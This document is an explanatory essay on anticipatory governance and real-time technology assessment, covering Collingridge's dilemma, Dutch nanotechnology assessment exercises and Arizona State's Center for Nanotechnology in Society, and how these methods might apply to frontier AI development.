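# Anticipatory governance and real-time technology assessment applied to AI

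## Why technology assessment moved into the research process

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects on society, meant to inform decisions about it. The US Congress created an office for this work in 1972 to advise it on new technologies, and European parliaments later founded their own. From the 1980s onward, first in the Netherlands and then in the United States, scholars of science and technology argued that advice to a parliament arrives too late to affect design. They proposed making assessment part of the research, while scientists and engineers are still choosing what to build. Public funders paid for large trials of this idea in nanotechnology in the 2000s and 2010s. The same timing problem is harder to solve for artificial intelligence, because a few private companies build the most capable systems, quickly and largely in secret.

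### The dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must still be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Other technologies by then depend on it, so changing it means changing them too.

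*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today those effects are obvious, but the car is very hard to change.

The parliamentary record of 1908 partly supports Collingridge's account. When the House of Lords debated motor-car legislation that July, Lord Willoughby complained mainly of dust, and then of speed and accidents (Hansard, 1908). A royal commission had already worked out how the dust increased with a car's speed. Willoughby suggested forbidding motorists to sound their horns, so that they would have to slow down at corners. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, put the number of cars in the country at roughly 60,000 and warned that drastic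 legislation would hit many workers and a large amount of capital. Collingridge placed economic resistance to control late in a technology's life, but in this case it had begun while the car was young and its critics were still worrying about dust.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and advised people to prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that this advice depends on the foresight that Collingridge rules out. Flexibility costs money, and a developer cannot tell how much of it to pay for without some idea of which errors are likely and how severe they will be. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees, and that most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and total rigidity.

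The legal scholar Edward Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that governments did reduce pollution from cars, though only after millions of polluting ones were on the road, and that civil aviation has been extraordinarily safe for decades. He finds that control has worked best where the harm follows a familiar physical route, where engineers and operators have built precautions into equipment and routines, or where the research itself poses the risk. It has worked worst where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and weakly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI looks much more like the difficult cases.

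### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the US Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technologies (quoted in Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025, *Back to the Roots*). The office operated from 1974 to 1995. Chairs of congressional committees requested studies, the staff convened expert panels, and the office's reports set out policy options but left the choice to Congress. *The Future of Technology Assessment* (Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon, 2005) counts 750 reports and technical assessments, on subjects from fertility treatment to climate change.

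The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995, after Republican leaders in Congress set out to cut spending. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties. The form of advice the office had pioneered continued elsewhere. The Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment for the 21st Century* counts 18 European technology assessment agencies. Congress has been building a similar capability in its Government Accountability Office since 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

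Scholars criticised how assessment was done, not just its budget. Rodemeyer, a former congressional staff member, writes that the office largely gave up long-range studies after members of Congress objected. Some members saw little practical use in them, and many conservatives suspected that forecasts would lead to regulation. Sarewitz, in the same collection, faults the sequence in which experts analysed first and politicians decided afterwards. Assessment was separate from innovation, done in a different place by different people. A good report might help a committee draft a law, but it had no way of reaching a chemist deciding which material to make next.

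In the early 1990s the Human Genome Project began to fund social scientists and humanists to study its ethical, legal and social implications. Sarewitz objects that the programme had no mechanism for feeding their findings back into decisions about the science.

None of this counts heavily against the office as an adviser to Congress, the role the statute gave it. Guston and Sarewitz (2002) argue in *Real-time technology assessment* that such a body leaves the research itself unchanged, but they say they are not arguing against having one.

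### Constructive assessment and its descendants

The idea of assessing technology during research is older than the Office of Technology Assessment. Guston and Sarewitz find it in *Science and Public Policy*, a 1947 government report by the economist John Steelman, who wanted social scientists to work "hand in hand" with natural scientists so that some problems would never arise.

Dutch scholars, including Johan Schot and Arie Rip, developed constructive technology assessment in the 1980s and 1990s, largely with the support of the Netherlands' technology assessment office. This approach uses assessment to inform a technology's design. Analysts map both the technology and its stakeholders, test the technology early under controlled conditions, and bring its developers into discussion with the public. Social considerations are then supposed to serve as design criteria alongside technical ones,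 before the technology becomes hard to change.

In 2002, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, the American successor to the Dutch approach. Their programme runs four linked activities alongside the research from its start: case studies of past technologies, mapping of current research, tracking of public attitudes, and joint assessment of possible effects. They kept the Dutch mapping and dialogue, and added historical comparison and systematic research on opinion. They dropped the experiments with new technologies, reasoning that their assessors would already be working where the knowledge is made.

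Guston and Sarewitz also answered the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, arguing that good decisions do not require accurate prediction. Nobody can forecast an individual hurricane far in advance, but building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. In their view, a society needs to be able to watch a technology closely and adjust in small steps. In 2002 nobody knew whether social scientists could give laboratories that ability, and Guston and Sarewitz proposed it as a hypothesis to test.

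This work belongs to a wider aim called anticipatory governance. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a broad capacity, extended through society, to manage emerging technologies while such management is still possible. Its three parts, foresight, engagement and integration, form the subtitle of *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008). Foresight explores several plausible futures in order to prepare for them, rather than forecasting one. Engagement is informed deliberation by members of the public about a technology under development. Integration is collaboration between social scientists or humanists and the researchers who make the technology, in the researchers' own workplace. In their 2002 article, Guston and Sarewitz had written that technological change is largely unpredictable and "thus not subject to anticipatory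 governance". By 2008 the term no longer implied prediction and had become the name of the programme.

Responsible innovation is the most general of these ideas and has had the most influence on policy. René von Schomberg, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and others formulated it in Europe between about 2011 and 2013, and the European Union made it a theme across its Horizon 2020 research programme. Its proponents ask research funders and researchers to anticipate possible effects, include outside voices, reflect on their own purposes, and change course in response. Genus and Stirling list Guston and Sarewitz's 2002 article among the works that established the field.

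Real-time technology assessment developed from constructive technology assessment. Anticipatory governance is the capacity that such work should build, and responsible innovation makes much the same aim a principle for funders and institutions. These approaches share a weakness. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite Collingridge but mostly neglect accountability and power, and that the approach can end up improving how a chosen path is carried out while paying little attention to how the path is chosen. Assessors who arrive in a laboratory after the funding has been committed are especially open to this criticism.

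### Why nanotechnology became the test case

Nanotechnology is the study and manipulation of matter at the atomic scale. The US government directed more than $400 million to it in fiscal year 2001 and justified the spending by promising sweeping benefits to society. At about the same time, the software entrepreneur Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating technologies could bring disaster. Guston and Sarewitz thought the promises were as exaggerated as the fears. They also saw an opportunity for social research, because researchers had not yet made most of the technical choices and public money was available to pay for it.

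Guston and Sarewitz concluded from the dispute over genetically modified crops that the parties had no satisfactory way to deal with it until it was too late. Beginning in 1986, the United States regulated the crops under a patchwork of existing laws, an approach that Lin (2011), in *Technology Assessment 2.0*, describes as a way to deflect calls for new legislation. Engineered varieties came to make up 80 per cent of the corn and 92 per cent of the soybeans planted in the country, although only about a quarter of Americans favoured having them in the food supply and most believed, wrongly, that they had never eaten any.

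In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. It required the national research programme to study ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns, to integrate that study with the technical research as far as possible, and to seek public input through means such as citizens' panels. These requirements gave legal backing to social scientists who wanted to work alongside nanotechnologists. The Act's list of concerns included the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity.

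Nanotechnology was also a difficult subject for technology assessment. Guston's 2014 article addresses the objections that it was hardly a distinct field and that the public knew almost nothing about it. Guston and Sarewitz had conceded from the start that the field was too large and varied for a single assessment, and they recommended pilot projects. AI is more familiar to the public because a great many people already use it. Its funding also differs. Companies finance most frontier development themselves, so conditions attached to public research grants do not apply to that work.

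### How a company makes a frontier AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work companies do to train and release them. Managers and researchers first decide how large the model will be, what data and computing power to use, and which abilities to aim for, often after experiments on smaller models. Pretraining then takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. During this stage, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Engineers can stop the run or alter the data along the way, but changing the basic design may force them to restart an expensive process.

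In post-training, developers use worked examples, human ratings and automatically graded tasks to shape much of how the pretrained model follows instructions, which requests it refuses and how it uses other software. They can repeat this stage far more cheaply than pretraining. Company staff do most of the testing, sometimes with outside specialists. Testers measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities and ways around its safeguards. Developers can respond to the results with more post-training.

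Companies often use a model internally before the public hears of it. Employees may use it to write code or help with research, including research on its successor, so some of its effects begin inside the company. The stages overlap, since a developer may be testing one version while colleagues use another and plan a third. Nanotechnology scholars use the term "midstream" for the period between the decision to fund research and the release of a product. For a frontier model, the midstream runs from the end of planning until just before release.

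A company that releases the model through its own website or a paid connection can still modify, restrict or withdraw it. If the company instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

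## Constructive technology assessment in the Dutch nanotechnology programme

Governments have usually managed technology by sponsoring its development and later regulating its use. In constructive technology assessment, developers instead treat social considerations as design criteria from the start. While still choosing materials for a blood test, for example, a team would ask whether nurses have time to use it and whether insurers will pay for it. The team would treat the answers as requirements, like accuracy and cost.

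In socio-technical mapping, an analyst records who is working on a technology, who else has a stake in it, what each expects, and which early choices are becoming hard to reverse. Early controlled experiments keep a project open to correction. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, cites a disposal site whose design allowed later changes to reduce risk, which gave designers and social groups time to negotiate what a safe site was. Dialogue has to include the people who make design decisions. In 1995 residents of Groningen held workshops on the city's traffic congestion and produced several feasible schemes, but no traffic engineers took part. In Schot's view, such an exercise loses its essential purpose without contact with designers.

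Schot and Rip observed in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (1997) that projects labelled constructive assessment had in practice concentrated on dialogue and on early contact between developers and people they would not normally meet.

Schot proposes three criteria for judging an exercise. Participants should anticipate social effects, treat technical and social design as one task (he calls this reflexivity), and ensure that developers, users and regulators learn from one another as the technology takes shape. These criteria concern the process, so an exercise can meet them without changing any product. Schot sets no goal such as less pollution or more privacy, and he assumes that a broader process will eventually produce technologies with fewer adverse effects.

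Constructive technology assessment had a limited record in the Netherlands before nanotechnology. Schot describes a technology assessment institution that introduced the idea and then gave up its prominent role in promoting it. A programme on sustainable technology planned to make constructive assessment an integral part of its work but used it only in very limited areas. The redesign of Rotterdam harbour's infrastructure followed many of the principles without explicitly invoking them.

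### How NanoNed came to fund assessment

NanoNed was a consortium of eight Dutch research institutes that shared equipment and expertise in nanotechnology and worked with companies such as Philips. By 2002 its acting director, David Reinhoudt, had noticed growing American interest in nanotechnology's societal implications and wanted to act early. He asked Rip to spend a million euros on technology assessment and told him a plan of a few pages would be enough. The programme began in 2003 under Rip's leadership.

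Arie Rip built the programme's constructive technology assessment around doctoral projects. The work produced eight theses, the eighth with matching funds from the University of Twente. The university's *Symposium in Honour of Arie Rip* lists five of his former doctoral researchers who worked on constructive assessment of nanotechnology.

Nanotechnologists had thus chosen to spend part of their own research budget on social questions, which Rip and his colleague Harro van Lente see as a sign of change in how scientists pursue new technology. The consortium also stood to benefit. Government agencies and reviewers told NanoNed that the assessment programme was very important to them, and its leaders acknowledge that such work helps a consortium justify its public funding. Assessment can do this even if it does not affect any research.

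### A lab-on-a-chip exercise, step by step

A lab-on-a-chip is a small device with fluid channels that lets a doctor or patient run a test without sending a sample to a laboratory. In *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, Van Merkerk (2007) describes an exercise on medical uses of these chips that he ran as a NanoNed doctoral researcher between May 2005 and February 2006.

An analyst begins by getting to know the field. Rip and his colleagues describe the analyst as a knowledgeable visitor who moves among laboratories, companies and conferences and is welcomed for offering useful, sometimes critical, observations. These visits are already a mild intervention, because the analyst's questions prompt researchers to think about where their field is going. Van Merkerk used about 20 interviews and extensive reading to map the field's history. He then wrote two three-page summaries, one of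 the history and the people involved, the other of the science. Every participant received both, so that an insurer or a civil servant could follow a conversation with a chip designer.

Van Merkerk next helped each participant build a scenario in an interview of one to two hours. The participant described the technology's situation in 2010 under technical, economic, political and socio-cultural headings, and explained how developments under one heading would affect the others. Van Merkerk collected 54 scenarios and put anonymous versions on a protected website for participants to read. In other NanoNed exercises, the analyst instead wrote several scenarios of how a field might develop, starting from the promises and commitments already visible in it, and brought them to a workshop.

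Finally, Van Merkerk held four afternoon workshops. He invited scientists, companies, medical professionals, policy makers, investors and health insurers, and patient organisations also took part. Nine out of ten of those invited came. He suggests several reasons for this, including that he had already met them all and had promised the whole project would take no more than a day of their time.

He varied the workshops to compare designs. Two consisted of insiders, mainly scientists and companies, and two mixed insiders with outsiders such as doctors and insurers. In each pair, one workshop opened with participants presenting their scenarios. The other opened with a vote on which issues to discuss, from a list of the points on which the 54 scenarios differed most.

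Thirteen people attended the mixed workshop on 1 February 2006. In the opening vote, they gave most votes to the question of what the real market would be in 2010, and then discussed it for half an hour. In the second round they proposed their own topics and asked who should develop devices that would benefit society but that no company was developing. Some suggested small coalitions to build, use and pay for trials. They then listed more than fifty possible products in ten minutes, chose favourites, and scored those from zero to ten for feasibility and desirability. The facilitator did not ask them to agree on a plan.

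### What changed afterwards

Van Merkerk interviewed participants again two months later, when they had returned to their normal work.

| What participants reported after two months | Share |
|---|---|
| Their scenario had changed, at least in its details | 85% |
| They took more people or considerations into account | 75% |
| They described the field differently to colleagues | More than 70% |
| They had a different attitude to collaboration | About 50% |
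| They had started something new | A few people |

The last row matters most because the method is meant to influence design. A few people had arranged to meet or had developed a product idea further inside their own organisation. None of this new activity brought insiders and outsiders together or produced a redesigned chip. There was also almost no sign of anticipation, the first of Schot's criteria.

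At the end of the workshops, 98 per cent of participants were interested in follow-up activities, and over 70 per cent expected the exercise to affect their work. But one scientist who went home full of plans to change his research and write new proposals had done neither two months later. Van Merkerk explains that people speak freely at a workshop and then return to deadlines and existing commitments. Another scientist told him that changes had to wait for new projects because the current ones were already running. If so, two months was too soon to look for action.

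The one piece of later evidence comes from the chip researcher Albert van den Berg. More than a year after the exercise, he told van Merkerk that a company founded from his group was now working with a health insurer. He also said the workshops had taught him why some innovations fail for reasons other than technology or money. However, van Merkerk states that the company's relationship with the insurer was not a direct result of the exercise.

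The evaluation has clear weaknesses. Van Merkerk designed the exercise, ran it and judged its effects, and Rip was one of his supervisors. The results rely on what participants said about themselves, with no comparison group of similar people who did not take part. Any change to a scenario, however small, counted as improved knowledge. Two of the six measures, changed attitudes and reflection, used answers to the same question. Van Merkerk acknowledges this overlap and recommends more distinct measures.

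The comparison between workshop designs is also weak, because Van Merkerk ran each design only once. In the insider workshop that opened with scenarios, only about 40 per cent of participants later took more people or considerations into account. He attributes the difference partly to an argument over one scenario, which took up a third of the session, and he recommends mixed groups that choose their own issues. But with a single run of each design, one stubborn participant could have produced much of the difference.

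*Tailoring CTA for emerging technologies* (Van Merkerk and Smits, 2008) presents constructive technology assessment (CTA) as a way to bypass Collingridge's dilemma. The evidence supports only the smaller claim that a carefully prepared afternoon with unfamiliar people changed how most participants said they thought about their field. It remained unknown whether such changes ever reach a design.

### From NanoNed to NanoNextNL

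The successor programme, NanoNextNL, tried to make assessment part of ordinary research training. According to *Risk Analysis and Technology Assessment in Support of Technology Development* (van Wezel, van Lente and colleagues, 2018), it ran from 2010 to 2016 with €250 million and more than 100 companies, universities and other institutions. The Dutch parliament had asked that 15 per cent of the budget, or about €37 million, go to research on risks and impacts. Technology assessment, which van Lente directed, was one of three programmes in this area. The other two studied risks to human health and to the environment, so much of the work was toxicology and measurement rather than constructive assessment.

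The main innovation was to require 56 of the programme's 225 doctoral students to include a section on risk or societal effects in their theses. A two-day course, which 83 people took, prepared students for this. Specialists also offered individual coaching, which ten students had taken up by the time van Wezel and colleagues wrote. Many students wrote only a brief reflection. One used technology assessment to identify suitable applications for an optical sensor, and concluded that the exercise took a lot of time and was most useful near the start of a project.

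NanoNextNL also gave developers a checklist, the Safety and Society Check, with ten questions on risk and six on technology assessment, and used it to examine business plans. Developers had to say, for instance, who besides suppliers and customers had a stake in the product, and how it would alter people's responsibilities and legal liabilities. Researchers also designed a "societal incubator", a protected setting in which developers, regulators and campaigning organisations could discuss a promising product openly. They hoped it would end what they called waiting games, in which a company delays investment until the rules are clear and regulators wait to see a product. When they tested the incubator, participants welcomed it.

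In a questionnaire sent one to three years after the course, 78 per cent of those who replied said they knew what risk analysis and technology assessment involved and how to apply them in their research. Van Wezel and colleagues, who worked in the programme, do not say how many replied. They describe greater awareness, closer contacts between specialists and better use of safety information that developers already had. They do not identify a product that a developer altered or abandoned as a result. They recommend involving assessors when scientists write research proposals, because the students' projects were already under way when they took the course.

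NanoNed's leaders make a similarly modest claim for the earlier programme, saying that it supplied tools and approaches that help people reflect on how technology and society shape each other. The theses and workshops support that description but do not establish whether the reflection changed the technology.

### Who sets the terms

Audley Genus and Anne-Marie Coles argued in 2005 that advocates of constructive assessment need to deal openly with the structural limits on broadening a debate. They added that differences in rhetorical skill may put citizens without expert training at a disadvantage even when they take part. Schot had conceded part of this in 2001, when he wrote that proponents had not made democratic criteria a prominent goal, although he expected the practice to make design more democratic.

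The lab-on-a-chip exercise gives some support to Genus and Coles's concern. Van Merkerk's list of invited groups includes no environmental or consumer organisation. When participants in the February workshop voted on what to discuss, the market received 8 of the 36 votes and the privacy and availability of genetic information received none. Participants could have raised privacy in the next round, but a process that lets companies, doctors and insurers choose the agenda will tend to favour their concerns.

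The transcripts show that scientists and companies argued at length in the insider workshops about what was technically feasible. In the mixed workshops, outsiders occasionally asked whether the technology had limits, insiders assured them that the technology was not the problem, and the discussion moved on. Van Merkerk considers this efficient because it left time for wider questions about health care. It also meant that outsiders accepted the developers' word on a question the developers disputed among themselves.

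Hanssen, Walhout and van Est wrote *Ten lessons for a nanodialogue* (2008) for the Rathenau Institute, the Dutch technology assessment office. They observed that the wider Dutch discussion of nanotechnology had begun in a "select circle" of scientists, managers and policy makers, and that campaigning organisations had joined only recently. They recommended that the government help smaller organisations acquire the knowledge they needed to take part, which is a practical answer to the inequality that Genus and Coles describe. They also thought it too early to involve most of the public, because so few people knew what nanotechnology was.

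Rip and his colleagues reply that the workshops have aims besides participation and empowerment. A good scenario gives a workshop substance, and it should challenge participants as well as seem relevant to them. It can show a company how its plans look to a regulator or a patient, and in later interviews some participants said that they had been able to look beyond their own interests. Rip and his colleagues admit that some people find this easier than others. They also see a risk that scientists and policy makers will treat social scientists as service providers, which would make it harder for social scientists to criticise the people who give them access and funding.

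They also answer the objection that nobody can predict a technology's effects. They argue that an anticipation can be useful without being correct. For example, a scenario might describe a diagnostic chip failing because insurers refuse to pay for it. If this leads the chip's developers to consult insurers and change their plans, they may prevent the failure, and the scenario will have been useful even though its prediction was wrong. This is a good defence of scenarios against a demand for accurate forecasts, but it means that the method has to be judged by whether people acted differently, rather than by its accuracy. Van Merkerk's results were weakest on that point.

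A French case that Rip studied with other researchers comes closer to passing this test. Local stakeholders and scientists worked together on the design of a field trial of genetically modified vines, and their discussions affected what the scientists did. In August 2010 opponents of genetic modification destroyed the vines. Involving local stakeholders in the design had not secured the consent of people who rejected the technology altogether.

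### Applying the method to AI

None of these results comes from an AI developer, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from nanotechnology. Van Wezel and colleagues suggest that their approach could help with other emerging technologies, and advise governments to include it in their investments from the start. That advice fits publicly funded AI research better than privately funded frontier development.

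Parts of the Dutch method would need little change to work for AI. A company planning an AI system could ask employees, customers, regulators and people the system would affect to write individual scenarios, then bring these groups together in workshops before deciding what data to collect or which abilities to develop. The checklist's questions about responsibilities and liabilities apply to an AI system that writes software or advises patients as well as they do to a diagnostic chip.

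Mapping would be harder for AI, because an outside analyst would need a company's permission to learn how it plans to train its next model. Van Merkerk could reconstruct the state of chip research from interviews and published work. His exercise also took about nine months, longer than many training runs. Frequent new versions could partly compensate for this, since the scientist who had to wait for a new project before changing anything would not wait long at an AI company.

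The exchange about technical limits is a warning for any mixed workshop on AI. Doctors and insurers could let a chip's makers judge its feasibility with little danger, because a chip that failed would probably never reach them. But whether a frontier model's safeguards work is one of the main questions, and a workshop that took the developer's word for it would skip the issue on which outsiders most need evidence.

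## The design of real-time technology assessment and its trial at Arizona State University

Guston and Sarewitz wanted assessment to continue for as long as the research did, unlike Van Merkerk's workshops, where chip researchers spent an afternoon with doctors and insurers and then returned to projects already under way. *Real-time technology assessment* describes four kinds of social research that would run simultaneously within the research enterprise, each supplying the others with material. Specialists already practised all four separately, and Guston and Sarewitz claimed novelty only for combining them. They offered a general framework rather than step-by-step instructions.

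They illustrated it with two products that nanotechnology might make possible. One was an artificial cell that would live by photosynthesis and could deliver drugs, process chemicals or clean up pollution. The other was an artificial zeolite, a crystal with tiny pores sized to trap a particular pollutant. Engineers might release these crystals into dirty air, where they would float and remove the pollutant.

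### What each component does

Analogical case studies start from the history of earlier technologies. Researchers record who responded to a past innovation, how, and through which channels. They then form hypotheses about the new technology and list things to watch for. They do not extrapolate directly, because every case has its own circumstances.

For the artificial cell, Guston and Sarewitz suggest two lines of precedent. An analyst could treat the cell as the latest medical implant, following prosthetics, organ transplants and artificial organs, or as another step in merging the natural with the artificial, with genetically modified organisms as the precedent. The public had reacted differently to the medical and agricultural uses of those organisms. The choice of precedent matters because an analyst working from implants will probably look to patients and surgeons, while one working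 from modified crops will look to environmental campaigners. Guston and Sarewitz acknowledge that the method depends on finding appropriate cases but give no rule for finding them.

Research program mapping uses publication records and interviews with scientists. Analysts search the records by computer to find out who is working on what, at any scale from a single laboratory to a whole field. They repeat the mapping over time to detect trends, and they present the maps at conferences so that the scientists concerned can criticise them. The maps show gaps in the research and points where a small intervention might have a large effect. Assessors also use them to decide which laboratories to approach. A simple map of nanotechnology from 1995 had already shown a wide range of researchers with strong divisions of interest and little exchange between them.

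For communication and early warning, researchers analyse media coverage, survey the public repeatedly, and study what people know and feel about a technology, including their hopes and fears. This gives an early account of which consequences worry people and which groups believe they have a stake. The zeolite's makers, for example, would be responding to public concern about air pollution, but people would breathe the crystals in. A survey could reveal objections to this, and so identify a possible "showstopper", while the crystal was still a laboratory project.

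This component has an ambiguous purpose. Guston and Sarewitz want it to help researchers understand the public, but also to help them avoid "conflict, opposition, and backlash". A laboratory that learns people fear inhaling its crystals could redesign them, or it could leave them unchanged and improve its publicity.

Technology assessment and choice brings the other results together. Assessors visit laboratories, read their publications and ask the researchers where they think their work is heading. They combine what they learn with forecasts, expert opinion and original research on ethics, law and the environment to write the first scenarios. Scientists and lay people then discuss these scenarios and look for ways to increase benefits and reduce harms. Throughout, the assessors monitor how the discussions affect the participants and decisions elsewhere. This work should produce revised scenarios,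 choices for researchers and policy makers, and a record of whether the assessment made any difference.

### From scenario S to S′ and S″

Guston and Sarewitz set out an idealised sequence for this last component:

1. Assessors work with a laboratory they have found through mapping, and write a first scenario of the technology's effects, called S.
2. Researchers from the laboratory meet members of the public. Together they develop alternative scenarios, S′ and S″.
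3. The researchers discuss the alternatives with colleagues. They may then pursue different questions, choose other applications or form new links with consumers.
4. The lay participants learn about the research and its possible uses.
5. Both groups report what they have done, in interviews, online surveys or diaries.
6. The assessors document that S′ or S″ has emerged instead of S.

The article gives no concrete examples of S, S′ and S″, but the zeolite crystals can illustrate them. Suppose that in S, a city releases the crystals into the open air. In S′, factories fix them inside chimneys, where nobody inhales them. In S″, the crystals float freely but break down harmlessly within days. After hearing people's worries about their lungs, a chemist might stop working on floating crystals and study how to bind them to a filter. If factories later bought the filters and no city released any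 crystals, the assessors would record that S′ had emerged.

The hypothesis behind the sequence is that public deliberation will "stimulate efforts to enhance desirable impacts and mitigate undesirable ones", through researchers' decisions about what to study. Guston and Sarewitz rightly call it testable, but the appearance of S′ would not be enough to confirm it. S′ could also have come about without public deliberation if toxicologists elsewhere had discovered that the crystals damage lungs, a regulator had banned their release, or the filters had simply been cheaper. S was also only an early guess about an unfamiliar technology, and such guesses often turn out wrong whether or not anyone intervenes. A laboratory that volunteers to host assessors may also already care more than most about safety.

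The reverse error could also occur if the chemist responded to the meeting as the hypothesis predicts and designed a good filter, but failed to sell it. S would then emerge even though the deliberation had changed the research.

A convincing test would therefore examine the researchers' decisions directly. It would need a record of the laboratory's plans before the first meeting, and similar laboratories that held no meetings for comparison. If the test also relied on scenarios, the assessors would have to write them precisely enough for an outsider to tell them apart. The diaries in the fifth step of the 2002 sequence could show when researchers changed course and what reasons they gave at the time, but the sequence includes no comparison laboratories.

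### Differences from the Dutch method, and expected obstacles

Guston and Sarewitz departed from constructive technology assessment by adding historical cases and systematic research on opinion, and by relying on polls, focus groups and scenarios instead of experiments with the technology.

Giving up the experiments makes unforeseen effects harder to discover. A small controlled trial, like the adjustable waste site that Schot described, can reveal them, while people can tell a pollster or a focus group only about effects that somebody has already imagined.

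Guston and Sarewitz also expected four obstacles. The first was scale, so they recommended pilot projects. They wanted pilots that were likely to succeed, and hoped that well-publicised successes would spread the practice. They expected this to take decades, as it had for energy efficiency and pollution prevention in industry. Choosing pilots this way makes sense for winning support, but it provides little evidence of how the method would fare in an ordinary laboratory.

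Participation was another difficulty, because public concern usually arises only after a technology reaches the market, sometimes long after, and few people will give up a weekend to discuss one that does not yet exist. Guston and Sarewitz suggested choosing topics close to existing controversies, advertising the events well and perhaps paying participants.

They also expected organisational problems, because social scientists and nanotechnologists would have different goals. But they were encouraged by their early contacts with researchers at Columbia University and Arizona State University, who had been receptive.

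The last obstacle was funding. Guston and Sarewitz knew of no American research programme with an assessment component of this kind. They proposed setting aside a small percentage of each programme's budget, as the Human Genome Project had done for research on its ethical and social implications.

### The centre and its work

The National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, instead paid for a separate Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU), with Guston as director. *Research Network Emergence* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) dates the funding from September 2005 to August 2016. The first award was $6.2 million, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. The foundation also funded a sister centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which focused more on risk. Together the two centres cost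 more than $23 million, according to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024). This was a little over $2 million a year for both, while federal agencies were spending about $1 billion a year on nanotechnology research.

The abstract of the first award, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, contains a bolder hypothesis than the 2002 article. It proposes that greater "reflexiveness" in research institutions can steer nanotechnology towards socially desirable goals. "Reflexiveness" here means social learning that widens the range of conscious choice, whereas Schot uses "reflexivity" to mean treating technical and social design as one task. The 2002 hypothesis concerned only researchers' efforts and decisions, but testing the new one would require evidence about how the technology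 itself developed.

Nine universities in the network contributed to the work described in CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2007 to September 30, 2008* (2008). Only three, Arizona State, Georgia Tech and Wisconsin–Madison, contributed to the work described in its *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* (2012). By then the centre was training about half a dozen junior researchers, two dozen graduate students and a dozen undergraduates at any one time.

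The centre reorganised the original components. It no longer gave historical case studies a separate programme, and it made the study of its own influence, originally part of the fourth component, a full programme.

| Component in 2002 | Programme at the centre | Examples of its work by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical case studies | No separate programme | A historical study of atomic weapons by Guston |
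| Research program mapping | Research and Innovation Systems Assessment | Analysis of publications and patents; a searchable definition of nanotechnology |
| Communication and early warning | Public Opinion and Values | National opinion polls; a survey of 363 highly cited nanoscientists |
| Technology assessment and choice: scenarios and deliberation | Anticipation and Deliberation | Scenario development; a citizens' forum with 74 people at six sites |
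| Technology assessment and choice: evaluation | Reflexivity and Integration | Social research inside laboratories; ethics teaching for science students |

Some of the mapping produced the kind of information the 2002 article had called for. The centre's researchers found that work on nanotechnology's environmental, health and safety effects was growing rapidly but still orders of magnitude smaller than nanotechnology research as a whole. Fieldwork in South Africa turned up only a few isolated cases of researchers exploring technologies for the poor. In Phoenix, the innovations nanotechnology could offer were a poor match for the city's sustainability problems. A funder could have used any of these findings to redirect money, but CNS-ASU's summary of them names no funder or laboratory that did so.

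The 2002 design also required the components to work together. CNS-ASU reported that two "end-to-end" exercises, each linking several programmes around one subject, produced novel insights. The first exercise was on nanotechnology and the brain, and the second was on equity. The first led to an edited volume, whose contributors found a substantive connection between nanotechnology and the enhancement of human abilities. In that exercise, social scientists coordinated their methods on a common problem, but they did not run the S-to-S′ sequence, which ends with a change in what a laboratory does.

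Teaching reached more scientists than the research programmes could. With the centre's help, Arizona State's doctoral programme in biological design made training in social questions compulsory. The centre's training video for a national network of nanotechnology facilities reached roughly 1,000 of their users, though by 2012 the network was moving away from it. The centre had also contributed to 39 student theses, 25 of them by undergraduates.

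The centre reported that by 2012 it had 145 journal articles published, accepted or under review, and that its work had received more than 1,500 citations. It also reported that its activities had helped generate $4.3 million in further awards at Arizona State, two-thirds of which came from a single $2.9 million grant for housing and development around public transport in Phoenix. These figures show that the centre was productive in research, but they provide little evidence about whether nanoscientists made different choices.

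### Influence on nanoscientists

CNS-ASU reported in 2012 that working alongside social scientists tends to make researchers more aware of the wider aspects of their decisions, can change what they do, and often has lasting effects. It based this claim largely on reports and unfinished manuscripts from the STIR project, which placed social scientists and humanists in 20 laboratories. In its summary, CNS-ASU did not specify how many researchers changed their practice or what they changed. The programme that ran these interventions was also responsible for assessing the centre's influence.

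The centre made a broader attempt at measurement in April and May 2013, when it surveyed all 798 people in its database, which included anyone who had attended even one meeting or event. Of these, 440 replied. Interviewers then spoke to 80 people who had been active for more than a year, including researchers, former students, entrepreneurs and policy makers. *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the knowledge the centre produced and its contribution to scientists' capacity to reflect on and respond to social concerns.

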